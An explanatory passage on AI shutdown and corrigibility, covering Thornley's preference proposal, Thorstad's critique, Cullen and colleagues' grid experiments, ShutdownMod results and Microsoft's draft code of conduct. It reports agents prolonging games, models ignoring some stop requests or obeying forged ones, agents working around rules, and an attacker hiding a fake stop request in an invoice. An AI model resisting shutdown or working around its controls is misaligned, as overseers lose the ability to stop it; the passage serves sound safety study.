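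Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. An accounts agent would prefer processing ten invoices by 3 p.m. to processing five by 3 p.m., but would have no preference between five by 3 p.m. and twenty by 5 p.m. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between two outcomes, a small bonus added to either one would make it choose that one, which is why indifference payments must be balanced so exactly. An agent that lacks a preference can still lack one after the bonus is added.

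Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents along these lines. The agents collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. They learned to make short and long games about equally likely, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad's main objection is that such agents give up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would always extend the game and collect 100, while a neutral agent would extend it half the time and average 50.5. The gap grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss, because it compares each result only with the best possible result for a game of that length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from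 usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The loss may be small in an accounts department, where the company decides how long the agent runs and can start it again. Obedience is a bigger concern, because a company needs its agent to stop every time, and the neutral agents still pressed the button that prolonged the game about half the time.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk, yet drop it when its owner asks. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its task unless somebody asks it to stop, and it could treat the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies here too. An agent with a faulty model of people's wishes might draw the wrong conclusion from the request.

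### Current models and Microsoft's draft code

In tests by laboratories and independent evaluators in 2025 and 2026, language models usually obeyed clear instructions to stop, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in three settings and found that together they failed to obey 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of stop requests. No model obeyed every request, and some also obeyed unauthorised requests when they could not check the source.

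Even a low rate of disobedience matters when a company runs many agents. If each of 13 agents disobeys a stop request 3.6% of the time and their failures are independent, there is about a 38% chance that at least one of them keeps going. Agents can also err by obeying a fake stop request, which an attacker could hide in an invoice to halt a company's payments. Stop requests should therefore come through a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

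In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI's rules for the company's own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a payment gate blocked the €40,000 invoice, a model following the code would report that the invoice was unpaid instead of looking for another way to pay it. The second requirement is especially useful because it covers Carey's case of an agent that never disobeys the switch but works around it.

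Microsoft had not yet used its draft code of conduct in training, so nobody knows how well a model trained on it would comply. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond.
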